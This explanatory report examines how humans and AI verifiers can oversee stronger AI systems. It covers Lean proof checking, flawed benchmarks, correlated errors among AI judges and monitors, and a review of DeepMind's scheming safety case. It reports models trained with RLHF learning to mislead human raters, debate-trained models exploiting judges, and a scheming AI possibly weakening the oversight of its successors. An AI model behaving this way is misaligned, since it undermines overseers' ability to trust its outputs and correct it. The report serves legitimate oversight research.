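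The researchers always knew which solutions contained a weakness because they had arranged for it, but a hospital would have to find out which treatment plans were flawed. Recognising harm afterwards is often easier than judging a plan in advance, for instance when a patient has an allergic reaction within an hour. It is much harder if the wrong therapy lets a cancer return years later, or if the patient recovers but would have recovered faster with another drug. Unreported harm would lower *λ*, making the program less cautious when it should become more cautious.

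A limit on average harm also offers little protection against a single disaster. Each decision counts for at most 1, so one catastrophic plan among 1,000 harmless ones raises the average by only about 0.1 percentage points. The method also doesn't try to reduce harm below the target, because it loosens its restraint after a run of safe decisions. The authors acknowledge that it isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement checks on individual actions.

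### Overseeing motives instead of answers

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study an overseer that can't do the task but understands the stronger AI's preferences. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired result. The paper is preliminary and its model is deliberately simple.

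In one possible medical version, the right dose of a drug is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A strong AI knows the right dose but prefers one that is too high by *b*. A weak monitor doesn't know the right dose but knows *b*, perhaps from reading the AI's reasoning. The monitor has a bias of its own, *w*. Harm to the patient is the square of the error in the dose.

The monitor could have one of three powers. The first is to either approve the AI's choice or impose a fixed dose of 0.5. The second is to set limits on the dose and let the AI choose within them. The third is to set the AI's rewards, which lets the monitor steer the AI to any dose. The table uses the paper's formulas for a monitor with a bias of 0.1.

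| Monitor's power | Average harm if the AI is unbiased | Average harm if the AI's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Set limits | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

More power lets the monitor correct the AI more precisely, but towards the monitor's own preferred dose. If the AI is biased less than about 9% of the time, simple approval causes the least harm. Between about 9% and 12%, limits are best, and above that, rewards are. Even under simple approval, the monitor's bias increases harm. Rejecting the biased AI's choice would cause an average harm of 0.083, slightly less than accepting it, but the monitor approves the choice because it also prefers a dose that is too high.

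Bergemann and colleagues then prove that a set of rules can remove the effect of both biases. The human designer needs to know only the largest bias the monitor could have. She gives the monitor a menu of reward schedules, each of which corrects one possible bias in the strong AI. If the monitor picks the schedule that matches the AI's true bias, the AI's best choice is exactly the right dose. If it picks another, the AI sometimes prefers an extreme dose, and the monitor would lose more from that dose than it could gain by cheating, so it does best by choosing honestly.

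The proof requires the monitor to know the strong AI's exact bias and the strong AI to know the exact right dose. The bias must be a constant shift in one direction, and both systems must respond perfectly to incentives of the assumed form. The designer must also be able to attach any reward to any action without giving anything up. Real models have no known bias that fits on a single scale, and their stated reasoning may not reveal their goals.

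Another problem is that the threat works only if the extreme doses are real options. If the monitor's bias could be as large as 0.1, the upper extreme must be above about 1.56, on a scale where the right dose never exceeds 1. If an honest monitor underestimated the AI's bias by just 0.05, the AI would choose that overdose for 5% of patients.

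## Which results can be checked without relying on anyone's judgement?

A physician, an AI critic or a debate judge can catch a fault only by recognising it. Some kinds of work can be checked in a way that doesn't depend on how much the checker knows. If the hospital's AI writes a program that calculates doses, a technician with no medical training can run it on 1,000 old prescriptions and count the answers that differ from the correct ones. Similarly, a computer can check some proofs, a second laboratory can repeat an experiment, and a forecast can be compared with the outcome once its date has arrived. In each case, someone still has to judge whether the check tests for what is wanted.

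### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics has the strictest check of this kind. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, is a programming language and a proof assistant, meaning software that checks mathematical arguments. Here is how it might check a proof that the square of an odd number is odd:

1. The author writes the statement in Lean. A number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1.
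2. The author writes a proof. The square of 2*k* + 1 is odd because it is twice 2*k*² + 2*k*, plus 1.
3. A large part of Lean called the elaborator expands the proof, including any shortcuts, into elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from Lean's axioms, the definitions or earlier results. Here it has to confirm that (2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1.

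If any step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof. How the author thought of 2*k*² + 2*k* doesn't matter, so an AI far above expert level faces the same check as a student. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor who can check that a company's accounts add up without knowing its business.

A bug in the software can make the check wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel, since fixed, that let a nonsensical proof appear checked. One protection is to run a proof through several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

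A proof that Lean hasn't accepted may still be right. Mathematicians usually skip steps that their readers can fill in, but Lean needs all of them. Someone who rejected every proof without a Lean version would have a very low miss rate but a high false alarm rate.

### Someone still has to read the statement

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Suppose the hospital asks for a proof that its dosing program never exceeds a drug's lifetime limit. The AI proves that "the limit minus the total dose is never below zero", which sounds right. But Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives zero. If the limit is 6,450 mg and a patient has had 6,500 mg, the difference is zero, so the theorem holds despite the overdose. The statement should have been that the total dose is at most the limit.

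Any kernel would accept the faulty version, because it is a true theorem. Someone who understands both Lean and the hospital's aim has to notice the problem. That person needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof.

Checking a proof by machine can save people a lot of reading. In August 2026, AI agents running on Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read those to trust the result. A misstated intermediate theorem might be useless, but it couldn't make a false final theorem pass.

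### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered all four within a day.

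| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Is the statement correct? | Used a version from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? | Several independently written checkers accepted it |

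Only the first question requires mathematical judgement, and people had worked on it long before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the statement entered Mathlib. This happened more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have worded the statement to suit it.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged the checks he ran at MIT. One independent kernel accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Claude Code helped him run the checks, but the result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement because it came from fixed programs that anyone can run again.

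The check left other questions open. Alpöge said he wasn't yet an expert in the parts of the argument Claude had worked out. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by December whether to award him its $1 million prize for a solution, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal AI system had proved that they do. The proof took a group of about 10,000 agents 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

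Mathematicians soon believed that the result was technically correct, but few could follow the 166-page paper. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins told Science News that he didn't think any person had completely verified it (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

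In October, *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof. This can happen because an AI translating a written proof succeeds as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the theorem. If the written proof has a gap, the AI may find a way around it. The theorem is then true, but the written proof may still be wrong.

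The result probably holds despite the mismatch. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper can't take the Lean check as proof that the paper's argument is correct.

Bastounis and his co-authors also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than determining whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. That rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't show how often translations fail in practice.

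People also disagree about whether OpenAI answered the right question. Its proof uses a fluid with a smooth external force. The official problem allows this, but many mathematicians wanted to know what happens without one. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a proof of that stronger result. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported shortly afterwards that nobody outside their team had checked it.

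A more serious dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a mathematically rigorous sense, which is part of a third prize problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. In the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless it comes with further properties. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole project, so his assessment is not neutral. But if he is right, the proof could be valid at every step and still not prove what the problem requires.

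### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, claims and assumptions. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while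 Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

Lean would catch a sign error that breaks an argument. Alex Townsend of Cornell said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Human review has been much slower than the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant and saw that only one had been formally verified. One mathematician called some of the texts AI slop, while another thought the papers he saw cited other people's work better than before. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians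 had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, given how little time anyone had had to read the papers.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would help reviewers decide how much to trust the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. If OpenAI had tried to formalise 100 randomly chosen manuscripts and found serious errors in 20, readers could expect serious errors in about one in five of the others. The number of successful Lean proofs alone doesn't give that estimate, because the manuscripts that were easiest to formalise may also have been the most reliable.

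Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. It accepts a valid proof whether or not the theorem was already known. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a well-known list. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that the list's owner had missed. In August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from GPT-6 Astra used earlier ideas without proper citation.

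### Tests and answer keys

The usual automatic check for software is a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the behaviour the program should produce. Passing guarantees only that the program behaves as required on those inputs. A dosing program that handles 1,000 old prescriptions correctly may still fail on the next one. Tests can also reject sound work, for instance if they require error message wording that the instructions never mentioned.

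SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, had this second fault. Human reviewers had screened its problems, and a program marked each solution by running tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flaws in the problems OpenAI didn't audit.

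The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model might therefore pass a flawed test by reproducing the expected solution from its training data, while a model that solved the problem differently failed. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI had an interest in explaining its models' failures, but the research organisation Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

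Comparing a model's answer with an answer key takes no judgement, but people have to write the questions and the key, and an automatic check repeats their mistakes every time it runs. In June 2026, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its benchmark that tests AI systems on very hard mathematics, to address errors in 42% of the problems.

Errors in an answer key matter more as the AI improves. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, and the AI never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

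| AI's true accuracy | Answers marked wrong | Of these, actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 25 (5%) |
| 98% | 69 | 49 (71%) |

When the weaker AI disagrees with the answer key, the AI is nearly always wrong, but when the stronger one disagrees, the error is usually in the key. A person then has to judge each disputed case, which the key was supposed to make unnecessary, and that person may know less than the AI.

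### Experiments that others repeat

When a second laboratory repeats an experiment and gets the same result, chance or a mistake in the first laboratory becomes a less likely explanation. The people who check the measurements don't need to be better scientists than whoever proposed the experiment, but they still have to judge whether it measured the right thing. For example, a drug might lower patients' blood pressure in every trial without helping them live longer.

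Experiments also take much longer to check than proofs. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times soon reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The Riemann proof, by comparison, passed its formal checks in a day.

Repeating the experiments could confirm what the enzymes do, but not how much of the discovery was Claude's. Someone would need records of what the researchers told Claude and what it suggested, and would then have to judge which contributions mattered. This matters for oversight because if Claude identified the system from the group's findings, its success is weaker evidence that it could make a similar discovery without them.

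### Forecasts that come due

A forecast can be checked by waiting. One common measure, the Brier score, is

*(p − o)²*

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the hospital's AI gives a patient a 90% chance of recovering within a month, it scores 0.01 if he recovers and 0.81 if he doesn't.

The AI can expect the best score when it reports the probability it believes. If it believes the chance is 70% and says so, it can expect an average score of 0.21. If it exaggerates and says 90%, it can expect a worse average, 0.25. A physician can calculate the scores without understanding how the AI made its forecasts, but she needs many forecasts, because an event with a 90% chance fails to happen one time in ten.

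People still have to choose the questions and define the outcomes. "Recovered" could mean that the patient left hospital or that he went back to work. The AI could also predict discharge dates very well without being good at choosing treatments.

A forecast about a treatment can be scored only if the patient receives that treatment. Similarly, the bail researchers could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. If the AI gives drug A a 70% chance of working and drug B a 50% chance, the hospital sees the result of only the drug it chooses. It could test the comparison by randomly assigning the two drugs to many similar patients, if that were ethical, but not for a patient whose case is unique.

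### Where no such check exists

For some decisions, such as choosing a cancer therapy or a line of research, the evidence arrives too late for any of these checks to help. Even if a research project succeeds, that doesn't prove it was the best choice, because nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced.

Other tasks have no agreed outcome to check against. Tests can't determine whether a treatment's side effects are worth bearing, whether an explanation gives a mathematician insight, or whether a research paper's conclusions are interesting. The original authors who rejected two AI-written papers judged whether the evidence supported the conclusions as well as whether the code ran.

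Automatic checks also miss omissions that nobody thought to test for, such as an allergy missing from a patient's record. A computer can prove that a system meets its written specification, but not that the specification includes everything people want.

Most real work combines parts that can be checked automatically with parts that need someone's judgement. For a treatment plan, the hospital can automatically check the dose arithmetic, the known drug interactions and whether the plan matches the record. The choice of therapy, the patient's priorities and anything missing from the record still need judgement. Automatic checks would give the physician more time for those questions without making her better at answering them.

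## Do the tiers fail independently of one another?

A treatment plan might have to pass two AI verifiers and a physician before it reaches a patient. Every check misses some faults, but a fault does harm only if it gets past all of them. This is the main reason for stacking checks, and it's a good one as long as the checks miss different faults.

### The arithmetic of stacked checks

Suppose three AI verifiers read every plan, any of them can block it, and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, 10% of faulty plans pass the first verifier, 1% pass the first two, and 0.1%, or one in 1,000, pass all three and reach a patient.

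Now suppose half of each verifier's misses come from a blind spot all three share, such as not knowing that a new drug is dangerous for people with failing kidneys. Of the 1,000 faulty plans, 50 have this fault and pass all three verifiers. Each verifier also misses 50 of the other 950 at random, but on average only 0.1 of those plans gets past all three. About 5% of the faulty plans therefore reach patients, fifty times as many as before, although each verifier's miss rate is still 10%.

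In general, the share of faults that pass *n* verifiers is

*b + (1 − b) × ((m − b) / (1 − b))ⁿ*

where *m* is each verifier's miss rate and *b* is the share of all faults that lie in the shared blind spot.

| Verifiers | No shared blind spot | 1% of faults in it | 5% of faults in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

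Adding verifiers brings the result closer to *b*, but never below it. The hospital can't discover *b* by testing each verifier separately, because it would measure a 10% miss rate in every column.

Verifiers can miss the same faults even when they don't share a gap in knowledge, because some faults are harder to spot than others. If each verifier misses 2% of the easier half and 18% of the harder half, its overall miss rate is still 10%. But 0.29% of faults pass all three verifiers, about three times the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent.

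Extra verifiers also block more sound plans. If three verifiers each have a 5% false alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, together they block 14% of sound plans. Verifiers that err on the same plans block fewer sound ones, so when verifiers are more alike, adding another blocks fewer additional sound plans but also catches fewer additional flawed ones.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

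Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. To find out how similar their mistakes are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would have:

*CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

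Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 91%, their CAPA is 9.7 / 18.7, or 0.52, compared with 0 for independent models.

CAPA counts two models as disagreeing when they give different wrong answers, whereas an older measure, error consistency, counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. CAPA can also use the probability each model gives each option, so two models split 51 to 49 in opposite directions aren't counted as disagreeing completely.

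Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each model with similarly accurate ones from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The researchers don't know what does. If the trend continues, AI verifiers will make increasingly similar mistakes as people come to rely on them more.

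In the same study, AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjustment for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model's written answers 71% correct and a Llama model's 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. A hospital that uses related models to write and check its plans may therefore have an unusually lenient verifier.

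In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

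The researchers then estimated what makes two models more likely to share a wrong answer. The last row of this table is the sum of the paper's estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face (349 models) | Helm (71 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same underlying architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
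| Both well above average accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Choosing a verifier from a different developer helps, but on Helm it mattered much less than whether both models were highly accurate. Models sold under different brands may also be the same underlying model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

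Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others by comparing answers with their own. The graders overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated stronger models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A verifier that checks a better AI this way will therefore tend to raise false alarms about its best plans and miss the mistakes they both make.

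### How many votes a panel is worth

Hospitals could also let several verifiers vote. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if each voter is right more often than not on a yes-or-no question and votes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether AI judges fail independently, using nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct.

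If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes:

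*k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. An *r* of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and an *r* of 1 means that they always err together. These judges had an *r* of 0.39, so their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. With the same *r*, no number of extra judges would bring the total above 2.6.

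Some sentence pairs were harder than others, but difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall on any dataset Kohli tested. However, he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may not capture what models find hard. The sentences were also often ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot replies in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but pairs of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Each judge made only about 30 errors, so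 the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68.

In the hospital example with a 5% blind spot, the correlation between two verifiers' misses is 0.47, so the example isn't unusually pessimistic. The comparison is rough because these studies measure all errors, not only missed faults. The correlation between pairs also doesn't determine how often all three judges miss the same fault.

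### A judge that works differently

A verifier with a different design might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking a piece of work. Ordinary language models reason about a criterion before giving a verdict, whereas decision models return only a probability for each permitted verdict. The paper compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models on essays, chatbot replies and other work that people had already marked.

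They collected each decision model's 84 most confident errors and checked whether the language models made the same ones.

| Decision model | Language models' verdicts that repeated its errors | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

This undermines one way to save money, which is to have a decision model judge every case and pass only the uncertain ones to a language model. As with any escalation rule, nobody corrects the decision model's confident mistakes. But escalating those cases would hardly have helped, because the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's mistakes. These arrangements often cost much less than using a language model for everything, but with the three original language models they improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

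Some of these errors are open to dispute. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on work that several people had marked, 62 were on work where the markers disagreed. The designs are also less separate than they look. The Decider started as a general-purpose language model, and some of its training examples were labelled by an OpenAI model closely related to one of the judges. Jev's training data are secret. The experiment still shows that a different output format isn't enough to produce different mistakes.

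### What diversity buys

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, using leading models from different developers did almost nothing to make their errors more independent. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different developers and 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. Changing the style of the instructions made no difference on the same test. Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap, with a correlation of 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one.

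| Panel | Average accuracy | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leading models (GPT, Claude, Grok) | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 5 small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 6 leading and 5 small models | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models had the fewest effective votes but the best results, because a judge can be independent simply by making many mistakes that the others don't make. On a second dataset, where the leading models were only 71% accurate on average, the mixed panel outperformed them, 71.3% to 68.0%. Weak but different judges seem most useful where the strong ones are unreliable.

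A different method of checking can help more, but how much depends on its power over the final decision. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven AI judges with a separate verification signal. The panel became more accurate, although its number of effective votes didn't clearly change. All the improvement came from close decisions, where one vote could change the result. In the main experiment, only 199 of the panel's 569 errors were in close decisions. If the signal had been able to block an output by itself, it could also have corrected some of the other 370, though with more false alarms.

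A hospital can check doses automatically with a program that adds them up. The program may have bugs, but they are unlikely to make it miss the same errors that three language models miss. Any error it finds should therefore stop the plan outright instead of counting as one vote among several.

In all of these comparisons, the judges read the same material. Differences in information may matter more, because even very different verifiers will miss an allergy if they all read a summary that leaves it out. One verifier could read the original record instead, and the physician could speak to the patient. The bail judges who outperformed an algorithm seem to have benefited from information it lacked.

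A hospital can test whether its three verifiers miss the same faults by planting known faults and counting how many pass all three. If 5% of faults do, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 60 planted faults will. Sixty faults are therefore enough to detect a large shared blind spot, but only if someone thought to plant that kind of fault.

### Training against an overseer

Even if two checks start out independent, training can change which faults reach them. If developers train the hospital's AI to write plans that the first verifier approves, the AI learns to avoid the faults this verifier catches. The faults that remain are the ones the verifier misses.

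In the earlier example, the first verifier misses 100 of 1,000 faulty plans, including 50 in the blind spot it shares with the second verifier. If training removes the 900 faulty plans the first verifier catches and adds no new ones, the second verifier misses about 53 of the remaining 100. Its miss rate rises from 10% to 53%, although it was not used in the training and has not changed.

Patients are still better off in this example, because the AI makes fewer mistakes and no more of them get through than before. But training may also reward new faults that the verifier can't see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found evidence of this with human overseers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. After a model was trained this way, people became worse at judging its answers, even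 though nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on a reading comprehension test and by 18% on programming problems.

Those were 2024 models, and later findings are mixed. In the 2026 work on debate training, for example, models became more accurate but also learned to exploit their judge. So training against an overseer doesn't always make a system worse, but it does make the overseer's approval weaker evidence that the system hasn't become worse.

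The usual precaution is to keep at least one overseer out of training. As the example shows, this doesn't fully protect an overseer that shares a blind spot with the one used in training. The protection also weakens if developers keep changing the system until the held-out overseer approves, because they are then using that overseer's verdicts to select the system, even if the verdicts are never used in training.

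### When the physician sees the verdict first

When a physician checks plans after an AI verifier, what matters is her miss rate on plans the verifier has wrongly approved, which may be much higher than her usual miss rate. Showing her the verifier's verdict can weaken her check further. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, people who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning accepted more of its errors.

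In the heart-sound trial, deciding first didn't protect physicians, who could still change their answers afterwards. A hospital could instead record the physician's first verdict and send any disagreement with the AI to a third check. This would preserve her independent judgement as evidence, even if she later found the AI convincing.

Human reviewers can influence each other in the same way. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, had six people read the same argument and write down their doubts separately before discussing them. They also recommend that outside reviewers form their own view of the main risks before reading the developer's.

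### AI that builds the tools for overseeing AI

That team reviewed a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published it in 2025 for its internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

According to the reviewers, DeepMind argues that a scheming AI could cause severe harm only if it were as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation well enough. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. The argument assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, and that the company would oversee an AI about as well. DeepMind pointed out weaknesses in this assumption, including that an AI can act faster than a person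 and that a company may check the AI's work less to save money. It still expected the argument to hold for the near future.

Barrett and colleagues object that the oversight isn't independent of the AI. DeepMind uses AI to help build and evaluate the systems meant to constrain AI, so a misaligned model could weaken the checks on its successors. Tests of the current model might not detect this, because the harm would come later, from a more capable model. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, but rising.

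They consider a second route highly plausible without strong safeguards, and it doesn't require a misaligned AI. Engineers hand more and more safety work to the model because it does the work well, until nobody understands the tools well enough to notice an error. In a hospital, three verifiers from different developers might all receive patient records through a program that the treatment-planning AI wrote. If the program drops one entry in a hundred, all three verifiers will lack the same entries, however different they are.

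The reviewers say that DeepMind provided no evidence that its layers of oversight fail independently, and they want to see how DeepMind's own reviewers and monitors perform under realistic conditions. They also found that nine of the eleven tests of whether the model understood its situation measured essentially the same ability, so they count the eleven as about three distinct tests.

They also challenge the comparison with human employees. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders within 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million, without anyone having to deceive an overseer. This example is a good objection to the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, but a weaker one to DeepMind's narrower argument about scheming.

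The review doesn't show that any AI has weakened DeepMind's oversight. The reviewers had little contact with the company and no access to its internal systems, so DeepMind may have better evidence that it hasn't published. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, yet they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Even so, a company that relies on several layers of oversight should be able to say which of them depend on the same model, data or code. Barrett and colleagues recommend that an independent party verify the evaluation tools as well as the model, but this would add little protection if the verifier used another copy of the same AI.

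## What do laws and developers rely on, and how did it hold up in 2026?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI, but it did not apply in 2026 because the EU postponed it in July, less than a month before it would have taken effect. Oversight of the most capable systems therefore depended mostly on measures their developers had set up, some of which failed.

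### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider can build some safeguards into the system and leave others to the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. Either way, the overseers must be able to do five things. The second column shows roughly which of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight each one serves.

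| What an overseer must be able to do | Condition it serves |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Causal power |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Causal power |

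Nothing in the list concerns the remaining condition, which is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

A provider can supply a stop button for an AI of almost any ability, but it is much harder to help a physician interpret the plans of an AI that has surpassed her. Article 14 requires such help only "as appropriate and proportionate", which doesn't specify how much understanding is enough when no physician could fully interpret a plan.

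Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Being aware of the bias may not reduce it much. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, raters relied too heavily on the AI's verdicts despite several warnings in the interface.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list of suspects, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second person helps less if the same lookalikes tend to fool both.

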